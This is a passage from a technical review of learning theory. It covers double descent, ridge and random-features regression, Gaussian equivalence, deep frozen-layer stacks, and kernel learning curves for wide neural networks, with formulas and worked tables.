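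Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, simulated gradient descent with 300 inputs and found excellent agreement with this theory throughout training, for P equal to N0/2, N0 and 2N0. The formula describes typical training sets, while *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) analyses atypical ones in which a few unusually small eigenvalues can push the error far above the Marchenko-Pastur prediction.

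### What a ridge penalty does to the peak

A ridge penalty κ replaces the factor 1/λ in the noise term by λ/(λ + κ)², which never exceeds 1/(4κ). Small eigenvalues can no longer do unlimited harm. The price is some shrinkage of the signal, and the best compromise is κ = (Δ/S)(N0/P). To write the resulting error, let h(g, r) be the positive solution of

h² + h(g + r − 1) = g.

The excess error at the best penalty is S·h(Δ/S, P/N0). The table shows that it falls steadily with P and is 0.39 at P = N0. Advani and Saxe note that no algorithm can do better when the noise and the teacher's weights are Gaussian. In their example, stopping gradient descent at the right time performs within 3 per cent of the best penalty, because directions with small eigenvalues are the slowest to learn and training stops before the weights fit the noise in those directions.

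These results assume isotropic inputs, which vary equally in all directions. Hastie and colleagues also studied inputs that vary mostly along a few directions, with the target lying in those directions. In that case, the error can keep falling as inputs are added, and the best penalty can be zero.

### Adding a frozen random layer

In linear regression, the number of weights equals the number of inputs, so widening the model requires changing the data. In the random-features model, the width can change independently of the number of inputs. The model has N hidden units with fixed random weights, and ridge regression fits only the output weights. Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the model's test error in the proportional limit, for inputs and hidden weight vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √N0.

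Gaussian equivalence extends random-matrix formulas to the outputs of a nonlinear layer. The input to unit i, u = wᵢ·x/√N0, is close to a standard Gaussian variable G. Split the activation function into a constant, a linear part and a remainder:

σ(u) = μ₀ + μ₁u + remainder, with μ₀ = E σ(G), μ₁ = E Gσ(G) and μ⋆² = E σ(G)² − μ₀² − μ₁².

The remainder has variance μ⋆² and no correlation with u. Two units' remainders correlate roughly as the square of the cosine between their weight vectors, and for random vectors this is about 1/N0. They therefore behave almost like independent noise, and the layer has the same test error as

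μ₀ + μ₁ wᵢ·x/√N0 + μ⋆zᵢ,

where the zᵢ are fresh independent Gaussian numbers for every example. For the common ReLU activation, max(0, u), μ₁ is 0.5 and μ⋆ is 0.30. Mei and Montanari proved the equivalence for ridge regression in this setting.

A layer that acts as a linear map plus noise can only help to learn linear functions. If the target has a linear part of variance S and a nonlinear part of variance S′, the excess error is

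S·B + (Δ + S′)·V + S′.

The nonlinear part of the target adds error that the network can never remove, and it also acts as extra label noise. In simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples, Mei and Montanari compared a noisy linear target with two noiseless targets whose nonlinear parts had the same variance as that noise. The three error curves were nearly identical.

B and V depend on N/N0, P/N0, the ratio ζ = μ₁/μ⋆ and the penalty. To find them, one solves two coupled equations,

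ν₁ = −(N/N0) / [ξ + ν₂ + ζ²ν₂/(1 − ζ²ν₁ν₂)],

and the same equation with ν₁ and ν₂ exchanged and P in place of N. Here ξ is an imaginary number proportional to the square root of the penalty. The unknowns are traces of the resolvent of one large matrix, with a block for the units and a block for the examples. B and V are ratios of polynomials in the product ν₁ν₂. Mei and Montanari obtained them by differentiating the logarithm of that matrix's determinant, much as derivatives of log Z give errors in the Gibbs approach.

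### How the error depends on width and on data

As the penalty goes to zero, the result becomes simple enough to read. Take a linear target. For N below P the excess error is

S·A·P/(P − N) + Δ·N/(P − N), with A = h(1/ζ², N/N0).

A is the fraction of the signal that N units would miss even with unlimited data. The function h from ridge regression reappears because recovering x from N noisy units is the same problem as recovering w* from P noisy labels. When N is greater than P, the error is a constant plus a second constant divided by N − P. With 100 inputs, 300 examples, S = 1, Δ = 0.25 and ReLU units, the error is 0.108 + 118/(N − 300).

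| Hidden units N | Signal term | Noise term | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 270 | 1.63 | 2.25 | 3.88 |
| 330 | 1.48 | 2.58 | 4.06 |
| 600 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| no limit | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The error follows a double-descent curve. It falls to about 0.80 near 100 units, rises to a peak at N = P, and then drops well below its earlier minimum. In isotropic linear regression with a fixed signal, by contrast, the best model always has fewer weights than examples. Both terms diverge at N = P, so the layer's own remainders are enough to cause the peak even if the labels contain no noise.

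With 300 training examples, the error approaches 0.108 as the layer widens indefinitely. With 300 units, it approaches 0.145 as the training set grows indefinitely, because the units give only a noisy view of the input. More data can also increase the error. At 300 units, the error is 0.75 with 100 examples, diverges at 300 examples and is still 0.54 with 600.

A very wide frozen layer is equivalent to linear ridge regression, even with no explicit penalty. Averaging over many units turns their remainders into a constant on the diagonal of the kernel, which acts as a penalty. In units where the best penalty is Δ/S, this built-in penalty is 1/ζ², or 0.36 for ReLU. The best penalty in the example is only 0.25, so any added penalty increases the error, which at 0.108 is already close to the 0.106 of perfectly tuned linear regression. Mei and Montanari found that added penalty increases the error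 whenever the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a critical value. Their expression for this value simplifies to ζ², or 2.75 for ReLU. With noisier labels, some added penalty helps, and tuning the penalty separately at each width removes the peak.

### An extra peak for the tangent kernel

The tangent kernel includes the first layer's weights in the theory but keeps the features fixed. It measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the output's gradients at those inputs, taken with respect to all the weights at their random initial values. Regression with this kernel describes gradient descent as long as the weights barely move.

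Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, split the kernel into a part for each layer. The first-layer part has rank at most N·N0, and the second-layer part has rank at most N. Test error can peak when the rank of either part is just enough to fit P examples, so they expected one peak where the total number of weights is about P and another at N = P, where the number of weights is of order P². Their exact calculation covers the second peak. There the first-layer part acts as a linear kernel plus a constant on the diagonal, and the constant works like a ridge penalty, reducing the peak to a low hump. When they made the initial output weights smaller, the first-layer part shrank and the hump became a sharp peak again.

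Simulations showed both peaks in a single error curve, a pattern Adlam and Pennington call triple descent. They also trained real ReLU networks by gradient descent on 6,000 examples with 750 inputs each. The peaks should be near 8 and 6,000 hidden units in this setup, and both appeared. The trained networks' error differed visibly from the kernel's until the width was well above P. At smaller widths the tangent kernel changes during training, and the theory does not include this change.

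### Peaks in trained networks

Advani and Saxe trained student networks first with a frozen first layer and then with both layers learning. The students had 15 inputs and 300 examples, labelled by a ReLU teacher with 30 hidden units and as much noise as signal. With the first layer frozen and long training, the error peaked near 300 hidden units, as the theory predicts. With both layers trained, the peak moved to about 19 units, where the number of weights, N·N0 + N, equals the number of examples, P. The frozen-layer formula therefore overestimates the width at the peak by a factor of 16. When both layers were trained, the error at the peak also levelled off during training instead of diverging.

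In both experiments, the error in the second descent did not fall below the minimum of the first. After long training, the best students were small, with about 60 units when the first layer was frozen and about 5 when it was trained. With early stopping, the largest students did best, with more than 16,000 units in the first case and 34,000 in the second.

Advani and Saxe saw the same overall pattern on 1,024 MNIST images of handwritten sevens and nines. The result is weak evidence about the peak's location because the training runs were too short to produce a clear peak and, with 784 pixels per image, the number of weights passes the number of images between one and two hidden units.

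Physicists were also studying the transition in trained networks, which they called jamming, after the way tightly packed grains lock together. Hastie and colleagues credit Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects loss landscape and generalization*, with finding a closely related phenomenon before the term "double descent" came into use. Mei and Montanari list *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019), by Geiger, Wyart and colleagues, among the works that observed double descent itself.

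The number of weights in a deep network is a poor guide to where test error peaks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) instead uses effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. The hypothesis is that the peak occurs where this number equals the training-set size P, so longer training can move it. The paper illustrates this with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 15 per cent of the labels made wrong. However, effective model complexity has to be measured through training runs, so unlike the frozen-layer formula, it cannot predict the peak in advance.

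Beyond the peak, wider networks usually do better. In *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 had its worst test error at 8 channels per layer, near the threshold where it began to fit the training data, and then improved steadily to 72.0 per cent accuracy at 4.15 million weights. A fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST digits improved only from 95.4 per cent at the threshold to 96.9 per cent with 93 times as many weights. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) reports that error fell steadily with width for networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, and fell faster with larger training sets.

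According to *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026), the second descent in a well-known early MNIST experiment began exactly where the experimenters switched to a different way of initialising the weights, so the switch may have caused it. The peak still appeared in a rerun on CIFAR images that used the same initialisation at every width.

If the theory is right that the peak comes from noise that each network fits differently, averaging several networks should shrink it. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) describes five-layer convolutional networks trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20 per cent label noise. Single networks showed the peak, and averaging the predicted probabilities of eight networks from Langevin sampling reduced it. Single networks also showed the peak when all the labels were random, so the peak can occur even when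 there is no rule to learn.

Double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests early stopping as a possible reason, which fits its effect in linear regression.

### When Gaussian equivalence fails

The equivalence requires the remainders of different units to be almost uncorrelated. If the inputs vary appreciably in only d directions, two units respond to the same few numbers, and the relevant squared cosine is about 1/d, however many pixels the image has. At d = 10, the correlation between every pair of units is around 0.1, which does not average away in a wide layer. Clustered data cause a different problem. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites results showing that a single Gaussian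 with the right covariance can give the wrong error when the inputs form several clusters and the teacher's weights correlate with them.

The linear-plus-noise model also fails for larger training sets. Once P and N are of order N0², there are enough examples and units to learn quadratic functions of the input, so the quadratic part of the activation no longer acts as noise. One can still build a more general Gaussian model by matching the covariance of all the features with the target. Wen and colleagues proved that even this model can fail for Gaussian inputs if the target depends on only a few directions.

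The simplest example from Wen and colleagues has the target (t² − 1)/√2, where t is the input's component along one direction. The fitted output is a multiple of the target plus Gaussian noise, and the target is a shifted chi-squared variable, which is far from Gaussian. Squared error depends only on means and covariances, so the Gaussian model still gives the right curve when both training and testing use squared error. If either uses another loss, such as the fraction of wrong answers, the prediction is wrong. Wen and colleagues simulated this with 50 inputs and 1,250 examples, comparing a target along one direction with a random polynomial for which the Gaussian model predicts the same errors. The model was right in every case for the polynomial but wrong in some cases for the single-direction target. They correct the model by keeping the few important directions as they are and replacing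 only the rest with Gaussian variables.

Training the hidden layer can create the same difficulty at smaller P. Suppose every unit's weight vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the target direction. The cosine between two units is then about 0.25. Its square is about 0.06, six times the value for random vectors with 100 inputs, and does not fall as N0 grows. The shared part of the remainders is a nonlinear function of the target direction, so the output weights can use it to learn what would act as noise if the layer were frozen. Wen and colleagues point to numerical studies in which Gaussian models were still remarkably accurate for trained networks and real images. Those models take their covariance from the actual features, so they can predict a network's error only after it has been trained.

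## Stacks of frozen random layers

The random-features model extends to any number of hidden layers, L. All L layers keep their random starting weights, and ridge regression fits only the output weights. For a single hidden layer, Gaussian equivalence replaces the units with a linear map plus noise. The same replacement works layer by layer in a deeper network, so a few numbers per layer capture the effect of depth.

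### The layer-by-layer recursion

Let layer ℓ have N(ℓ) units, with N(0) = N0, and let h(0) = x be the input. The frozen layers compute

h(ℓ) = σ(W(ℓ)h(ℓ−1)/√N(ℓ−1)),

where the entries of every W(ℓ) are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The activation σ is odd, like tanh, so it has no constant part. Write r(ℓ) for the variance of the number that arrives at a unit of layer ℓ, with r(1) = 1 for isotropic inputs. If G is a standard Gaussian variable, the coefficients of each layer are

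- μ₁(ℓ) = E σ′(√r(ℓ) G), the strength of the linear part;
- μ⋆(ℓ)² = E σ(√r(ℓ) G)² − r(ℓ)μ₁(ℓ)², the variance of the remainder;
- r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ)μ₁(ℓ)² + μ⋆(ℓ)², the variance passed on to the next layer.

The covariance of the units over random inputs then follows the recursion

C(ℓ) = μ₁(ℓ)² W(ℓ)C(ℓ−1)W(ℓ)ᵀ/N(ℓ−1) + μ⋆(ℓ)² I, with C(0) = I.

A linear network that adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance μ⋆(ℓ)² at every layer has the same covariance.

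The one-layer argument needs nearly orthogonal inputs. Bosch, Panahi and Hassibi (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Random Feature Models*, prove that a random layer almost always preserves this property, so the argument also applies to the next layer. They replace the nonlinear layers with noisy linear ones and show that the training error changes by about 1/√P, up to logarithmic factors. Their result also covers penalties other than ridge, but finding the error then requires solving a long nested optimisation problem.

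For ridge regression, Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, remove the layers one at a time through the resolvent. Let K(ℓ) be the kernel of layer ℓ, the P × P table of inner products between the layer's responses to the training inputs, divided by N(ℓ). Up to a constant factor,

(K(ℓ) + κ(ℓ)I)⁻¹ ≃ (K(ℓ−1) + κ(ℓ−1)I)⁻¹, with κ(ℓ−1) = [κ(ℓ)/η(ℓ) + μ⋆(ℓ)²]/μ₁(ℓ)².

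Here η(ℓ) is a number between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as the layer becomes much wider than the training set. Regression on ℓ layers therefore resembles regression on ℓ−1 layers with a different penalty. For two very wide tanh layers with no explicit penalty, removing the upper layer leaves a penalty of 0.011, and then removing the lower one leaves a penalty of 0.105 on the raw inputs. This penalty is implicit, as it is with a single wide layer.

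### The test error

Let C be the covariance C(L) of the last hidden layer, with eigenvalues tᵢ. Let T be the variance of the noiseless target and c the list of covariances between the target and the last layer's units. Label noise has variance Δ as before, and κ′ is the corrected penalty from the deterministic equivalent for ridge regression. The excess test error is

(Q + ΔD/P) / (1 − D/P), with

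Q = T − cᵀ(C + κ′I)⁻¹c − κ′cᵀ(C + κ′I)⁻²c and D = Σᵢ [tᵢ/(tᵢ + κ′)]².

Q is the error that ridge regression would make with unlimited data and penalty κ′. D is roughly the number of directions that the regression fits freely, and the error peaks when D comes close to P. In *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024) prove an equivalent formula for a broad class of fixed features, including deep ones with Gaussian inputs.

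If the target is the linear function w*·x, c is w* multiplied by all the weight matrices and all the factors μ₁(ℓ)/√N(ℓ−1). If the target is another random network with independent weights, only its linear part contributes to c.

The 2023 proof by Schröder and colleagues covered only targets that share the learner's frozen layers. They had a conjecture for other targets, which they tested with 1,000 inputs and a learner with two hidden tanh layers. The predicted curves agreed closely with simulations for ridge regression and logistic regression, a standard classification method. The 2024 theorem settles the ridge case once the covariances are known, but the accompanying recursion for them is proved only up to two layers.

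### What another layer does

Each layer multiplies the variances of the linear signal and of the noise from earlier layers by μ₁(ℓ)², then adds new noise with variance μ⋆(ℓ)². The ratio of noise to signal therefore rises with every nonlinear layer, even if the noise itself shrinks. For one, two and three tanh layers, the signal variance is 0.367, 0.214 and 0.149, and the noise variance is 0.027, 0.023 and 0.018, so the ratio rises from 0.07 to 0.11 to 0.12.

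A frozen layer thus makes a linear target harder to recover. If every layer has as many units as there are inputs, one tanh layer loses 24 per cent of the signal even with unlimited training data, and two layers lose 36 per cent. With four times as many units per layer, one layer loses 2.4 per cent and two lose 4.8 per cent.

The narrowest layer sets a further limit, because the linear signal passes through a product of matrices whose rank is at most that layer's width. If one layer has only N0/2 units, the network loses at least half of a linear target with a random direction, regardless of the other widths and the amount of data.

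With few examples and a weak penalty, the extra noise can help. Schröder and colleagues compared stacks of one to six layers, each with 4N0 units, at a fixed penalty of 0.001. The curves peak at P = N0, where there are just enough examples to determine the linear part of the features, and again at P = 4N0, where there are as many examples as units in a layer. Noise in the features acts like a penalty at the first peak but makes the second one worse. With a nearly linear activation (a straight line clipped at ±2.2), adding layers lowered the first peak and raised the second, while with tanh it raised the first and lowered the second.

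They attribute the difference to the total noise, which falls with depth for tanh and rises for the clipped line. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the noise relative to the signal rises for tanh too. Depth also spreads out the eigenvalues of the features, producing more small ones, and a fixed penalty has a larger effect as the features shrink.

The same work compared deep stacks with three-layer networks that had the same total number of hidden units. The wide three-layer networks usually had lower error, and the deep stacks did better only near a peak. A bottleneck of N0/2 units also reduced the error near a peak. Tuning the penalty removed both advantages, so depth and the bottleneck helped only by adding regularisation, which the penalty can provide directly.

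Bosch and colleagues found that, with 1.5 training examples per input dimension, two tanh layers had a lower test error than one at every width and penalty they tried. But each model's labels were a linear function of its own last layer, plus noise. The two models therefore learned different targets, so the comparison does not show which is better at a given task.

### Structured weights and trained features

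Trained weights have a structure that independent random weights lack. In *Learning Curves for Deep Structured Gaussian Feature Models*, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2023) used the replica method to study stacks of linear layers with correlated Gaussian weights. They found that correlations between the rows of the first layer can reduce the test error, while structure in later layers is generally harmful. The first layer probably benefits because it alone acts directly on the inputs, so its structure can favour the directions that matter for the target. Later layers receive a random mixture of those directions, so structure there probably mostly reduces the number of directions in use.

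In the 2024 extension to nonlinear networks, Schröder and colleagues let the weights of one layer depend on those of earlier layers. The covariance recursion has the same form, but it uses the actual weight matrices and adjusts r(ℓ) for their correlations. The predicted curve matched simulations in one test with 1,000 inputs and three tanh layers, where the first two layers had identical weights, the third layer's covariance depended on the first layer, and the target's weights were correlated with the learner's.

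They then applied the recursion to networks trained by gradient descent, which the theorem on random weights does not cover. They trained all layers of a three-layer ReLU network on 1,400 Gaussian inputs with the mean and covariance of MNIST images, froze the hidden layers, and refitted the output weights on training sets of various sizes. The formula, evaluated with the trained weight matrices, matched the resulting learning curve well. The trained features also gave a lower error than ridge regression on the raw inputs at every sample size, even though the formula treats them as linear features plus noise. Training had changed how strongly the features represent each input direction, which amounts to a ridge penalty that varies by direction.

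For real MNIST images, labelled by whether the digit is even or odd, they estimated the covariances from the data instead of using the recursion. The predictions agreed well with the experiments overall. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues had reported similar evidence in 2021, in *Learning curves of generic features maps*, including for features from pre-trained networks. They had also conjectured the error formula that the 2024 theorem confirms.

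These fits show that covariances can be enough to predict the error of the final regression, but they do not predict which features training will produce. The theory can also fail for losses other than squared error, since Wen and colleagues' counterexamples apply to deep features too. Schröder and colleagues expect their description to hold when the network's features remain effectively linear. Even a single gradient step with a large learning rate can add a few dominant directions to the weights, and it is not known when a Gaussian model with the right covariance still gives the correct error after such a step.

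### A deep random network as the target

Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, calculated the lowest error that any learning method can reach when a deep random network generates the labels and P, N0 and all the widths grow in proportion. The best learner knows the architecture and averages predictions over the Gibbs distribution of all the weights.

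The replica calculation relies on two conjectures. The first is that Gaussian equivalence holds for networks drawn from the Gibbs distribution, whose weights depend on the training data. This is plausible in the matched case, because a sampled student then has the same weight statistics as the teacher. The second is that student units do not specialise when P is proportional to N0, meaning that each student unit's overlap with every teacher unit is only about 1/√N0. Student and teacher then agree only through the linear parts of their layers.

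Let S be the product of all the factors μ₁(ℓ)², which is the variance of the target's linear part, and let S′ = r(L+1) − S be the variance of the rest. In terms of the function h from ridge regression, the optimal excess error for isotropic inputs is

S′ + S·h((Δ + S′)/S, P/N0).

This is the error of optimally tuned ridge regression on a linear target of variance S whose labels have extra noise of variance S′. The table gives the error for noiseless labels as a fraction of the label variance. In the last column, P/N0 is large, but P is still far below N0².

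| Target | Linear share | Error at P = N0 | Error at P = 4N0 | Error at large P/N0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tanh layer | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 tanh layers | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 3 tanh layers | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1 sign layer | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 2 sign layers | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 3 sign layers | 0.26 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Ridge regression on the raw inputs reaches these errors if its penalty equals the noise-to-signal ratio (Δ + S′)/S. Kernel regression, the limit of a very wide frozen layer, can also reach them, but its built-in penalty counts towards the required total. In one example from Cui and colleagues, the target has a hidden layer of tanh(2u) units, so the total penalty should be 0.19, but a kernel built from sign units already has a built-in penalty of 0.57. The best explicit penalty is therefore negative, about −0.24 in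 the kernel's units, and simulations with that value matched the optimal curve.

They also used gradient descent to train fully connected networks about twice as wide as the target on 500 inputs, and none beat the predicted minimum. For a target with one hidden layer of shifted ReLU units, results from a Monte Carlo sampler matched the formula. In classification, linear methods are not exactly optimal, but in their example logistic regression came within about 0.0001 of the best error rate.

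### Removing the layers one by one

Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, proved the equivalence behind this formula for Gaussian inputs and smooth odd activations. Their proof connects a network of L layers to one of L−1 layers through a family of intermediate models with output

√(1−t) × (output with L layers) + √t × [μ₁(L) × (output with L−1 layers) + μ⋆(L) × noise].

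In both the teacher and the student, the last hidden layer is intact at t = 0, and a linear map plus noise replaces it at t = 1. The proof bounds how fast the average of log Z per example can change as t goes from 0 to 1.

The part of the change that comes from single examples is small because averages over a layer's N units differ from their expected values by only about 1/√N. The rest comes from pairs of different examples. There are about P² pairs, so even small contributions could add up. But different inputs are nearly orthogonal, and for such inputs the nonlinear layer and its linear replacement give the same similarity to leading order.

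The difference log Z makes here has a direct meaning: apart from a simpler term, it is the information that each example carries about the teacher. Removing one layer changes this information by at most a constant times

(1 + √(P/N) + P/N)/√N,

where N is the smallest of the layer widths and N0. When P is proportional to N, each removal costs about 1/√N, and adding up L removals gives a bound that grows as L/√N. This assumes that the constant is the same for every layer. The theorem itself keeps L fixed while N grows, so it gives no guarantee for networks whose depth increases with their width. At N = 1,000 and L = 10, L/√N is already 0.3, before the unknown constant.

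Camilli and colleagues deduce that the optimal test errors of the deep and linear problems become equal as N grows. Each problem has its own teacher and training set, so this equality alone does not prove that ridge regression is optimal on the deep teacher's labels. The 2024 theorem on fixed features helps because it gives the error of ridge regression on those labels once the covariances are known.

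For random targets at this sample size, depth therefore doesn't help the learner. Even a student with the teacher's exact architecture and unlimited computing time does no better than tuned linear regression. Adding layers to the target only makes more of its variance look like noise.

### Why the reduction stops

The bound shrinks with N as long as P grows more slowly than N^1.5, which is about 32,000 examples at N = 1,000. The target has on the order of N² weights, or a million, so about a million examples could in principle determine them. Cui and colleagues tested this with 30 inputs and a target with 20 hidden units. When P was of order N0², a trained network had an error of about 0.00001, while the error of kernel regression was roughly a thousand times larger. The nonlinear part of the target was learnable, but not when P grows more slowly than N^1.5.

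The reduction also depends on the target being random and wide. A wide random network spreads its nonlinear part over very many combinations of inputs, and with P proportional to N0 there are too few examples to learn any of them. A teacher perceptron is just as nonlinear but has only N0 unknown weights. A student perceptron can learn it to any accuracy given enough examples per weight, while a method that treats the nonlinear part as noise cannot make full use of the same data. Real tasks may resemble either case, so the theorem does not show that depth is useless for images or text, even when P is close to N0.

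## Infinitely wide networks as kernel regression

The random-features model assumes that the hidden layers are frozen. In an ordinary network with standard scaling, the hidden layers also stop learning as the width N grows while the training set stays the same size. The network's predictions then become those of regression with a fixed kernel, which is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel for Bayesian learning and the tangent kernel for gradient descent.

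### Why the kernel becomes fixed

Before training, the output is a sum of N independent random terms divided by √N. By the central limit theorem, the outputs at P training inputs and one test input are jointly Gaussian when N is large. Their covariance is the NNGP kernel K(x, x′), the average of f(x)f(x′) over random weights. Bayesian learning then only has to condition this Gaussian on the observed labels. At temperature T the average prediction is

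f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + T·I)⁻¹y,

where K is the P × P table of kernel values for the training inputs, k(x) lists the values between x and each training input, and y lists the labels. This is ridge regression with a ridge of T. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, pointed out the cost: since the kernel depends only on the network's settings, an infinite Bayesian network cannot learn representations.

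The width N has to be far larger than the number of training examples P because a finite network's kernel is only an estimate, averaged over N units. For isotropic features, the Marchenko-Pastur law puts the eigenvalues of this estimate between (1 − √(P/N))² and (1 + √(P/N))² times their true value. Even with 100 units per example, they can be off by about 20 per cent.

For gradient descent, let u be the list of outputs on the training set. With very small steps it follows

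du/dt = −K(u − y),

where K is now the tangent kernel, built from the output's gradients with respect to all the weights. Every network obeys this equation, but K usually changes during training. Under standard scaling, each weight moves so little that K keeps its initial value as N goes to infinity, and that value no longer depends on the random draw. The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k then decays as e^(−kt). If the outputs start at zero, complete training gives the formula above with T = 0. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that early stopping acts much like a ridge, as it does in linear regression.

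### The ReLU kernel and the effect of depth

Let the weights have variance s_w (before division by the square root of the layer's input size) and the biases variance s_b. As before, r(ℓ) is the variance of the number arriving at a unit of layer ℓ. For two inputs of equal length, let ρ(ℓ) be the correlation between the numbers they produce there. For ReLU units the recursion is

- r(ℓ+1) = s_w r(ℓ)/2 + s_b;
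- ρ(ℓ+1) = [s_w r(ℓ) J(ρ(ℓ))/2 + s_b] / r(ℓ+1);
- J(ρ) = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ]/π.

The NNGP kernel of a network with L hidden layers is r(L+1)ρ(L+1), without s_b if the output has no bias. The tangent kernel Θ starts at r(1)ρ(1), and each layer turns it into

Θ(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ+1)ρ(ℓ+1) + s_w Θ(ℓ)(π − arccos ρ(ℓ))/(2π).

The last fraction is the probability that a unit is active for both inputs. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) write out this step for one hidden layer in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*. Repeating the step gives the kernel for a network of any depth.

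At the critical initialisation for ReLU (s_w = 2 and no biases), r stays constant and ρ(ℓ+1) = J(ρ(ℓ)). J(ρ) is larger than ρ unless ρ = 1, so every layer makes the responses to different inputs more alike. Two orthogonal inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.87 after ten and 0.996 after 100.

The same recursion gives the spectrum. For inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, the eigenfunctions are polynomials grouped by degree, with about N0ᵏ/k! of them at degree k. The coefficient of ρᵏ in the kernel's power series is the sum of their eigenvalues. Expanding J, applied once per layer, gives these shares of the total for the NNGP kernel:

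| Hidden layers | Constant | Linear | Quadratic | Higher degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Depth shifts weight to the constant function and flattens the rest of the spectrum. Linear functions account for 73 per cent of the non-constant part with one hidden layer but 26 per cent with ten. For one hidden layer, the tangent kernel is flatter than the NNGP kernel, with shares of 0.16 for the constant function, 0.50 for linear functions, 0.24 for quadratic functions and 0.10 for higher degrees.

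At critical initialisation the kernel approaches a constant slowly, with 1 − ρ falling roughly as 44/L². If s_w is below 2 and there are no biases, the kernel shrinks exponentially with depth, because each layer multiplies it by s_w/2. At s_w = 1, ten layers reduce it about a thousandfold, and a ridge that was negligible before the reduction then prevents learning. With biases, r settles at a positive value, but each layer multiplies 1 − ρ by at most s_w/2, so a deep kernel gives nearly the same value for every pair of inputs. If s_w is above 2, the kernel grows exponentially.

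### The learning-curve formula

The eigenfunctions φᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of a kernel satisfy

E K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) = λᵢφᵢ(x),

with the average taken over inputs x′. Scale the eigenfunctions so that the average of φᵢ² is 1, and write the target as Σ vᵢφᵢ. Here vᵢ is a coefficient of the target, not an output weight, and vᵢ² is the target's variance in mode i. Kernel regression is ridge regression on the features √λᵢ φᵢ.

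Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived the learning curve by adding examples one at a time. Let G be the matrix of remaining uncertainty about the target's coefficients, which starts out diagonal with entries λᵢ. A new example with eigenfunction values φ = (φ₁(x), φ₂(x), …) changes it to

G − GφφᵀG/(ridge + φᵀGφ).

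The average of this fraction is hard to calculate, so they averaged the numerator and denominator separately, which gives G²/(ridge + trace of G). Treating P as continuous turns the update into a differential equation that has an exact solution. A replica calculation with a saddle-point approximation led them to the same answer. With label noise of variance Δ included, the recipe is:

1. Find κ from Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + ridge/κ = P.
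2. Set Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).
3. The test error is P/(P − Σ Lᵢ²) × [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + Δ].

Here κ is the corrected penalty, written κ′ in the ridge regression formulas above. The ridge is P times the penalty in those formulas. The error includes the noise in new labels.

Lᵢ is the fraction of mode i that the average prediction recovers. Without a ridge, the Lᵢ add up to exactly P, so each example adds one unit to the total. Modes with large eigenvalues are learned first, which is called spectral bias. Overfitting raises the error by the factor in front of the bracket, because label noise and the unlearned part of the target both disturb the modes that the regression fits. The formula describes the average prediction. A single network drawn from the Gibbs distribution has an additional variance of κ Σ Lᵢ.

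Karkada and colleagues note that the formula is exact only if the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables and the number of modes at each eigenvalue grows in proportion to P. No real dataset meets these conditions, but in experiments the formula's errors are small even at modest P.

### Modes learned in stages

Consider the NNGP kernel of one hidden ReLU layer with N0 = 100. The 100 linear modes share 0.50, so each has an eigenvalue of 0.005. About 5,000 quadratic modes share 0.16, or 0.000032 each. All higher modes have eigenvalues far below κ, so together they add about 0.023/κ to the sum in step 1, exactly as a ridge of 0.023 would. Suppose the target has variance 1, half of it linear and half quadratic, and the labels have no noise. Ignoring the constant mode, which uses up one example, the formula gives:

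| P | L, linear | L, quadratic | Error, linear part | Error, quadratic part | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

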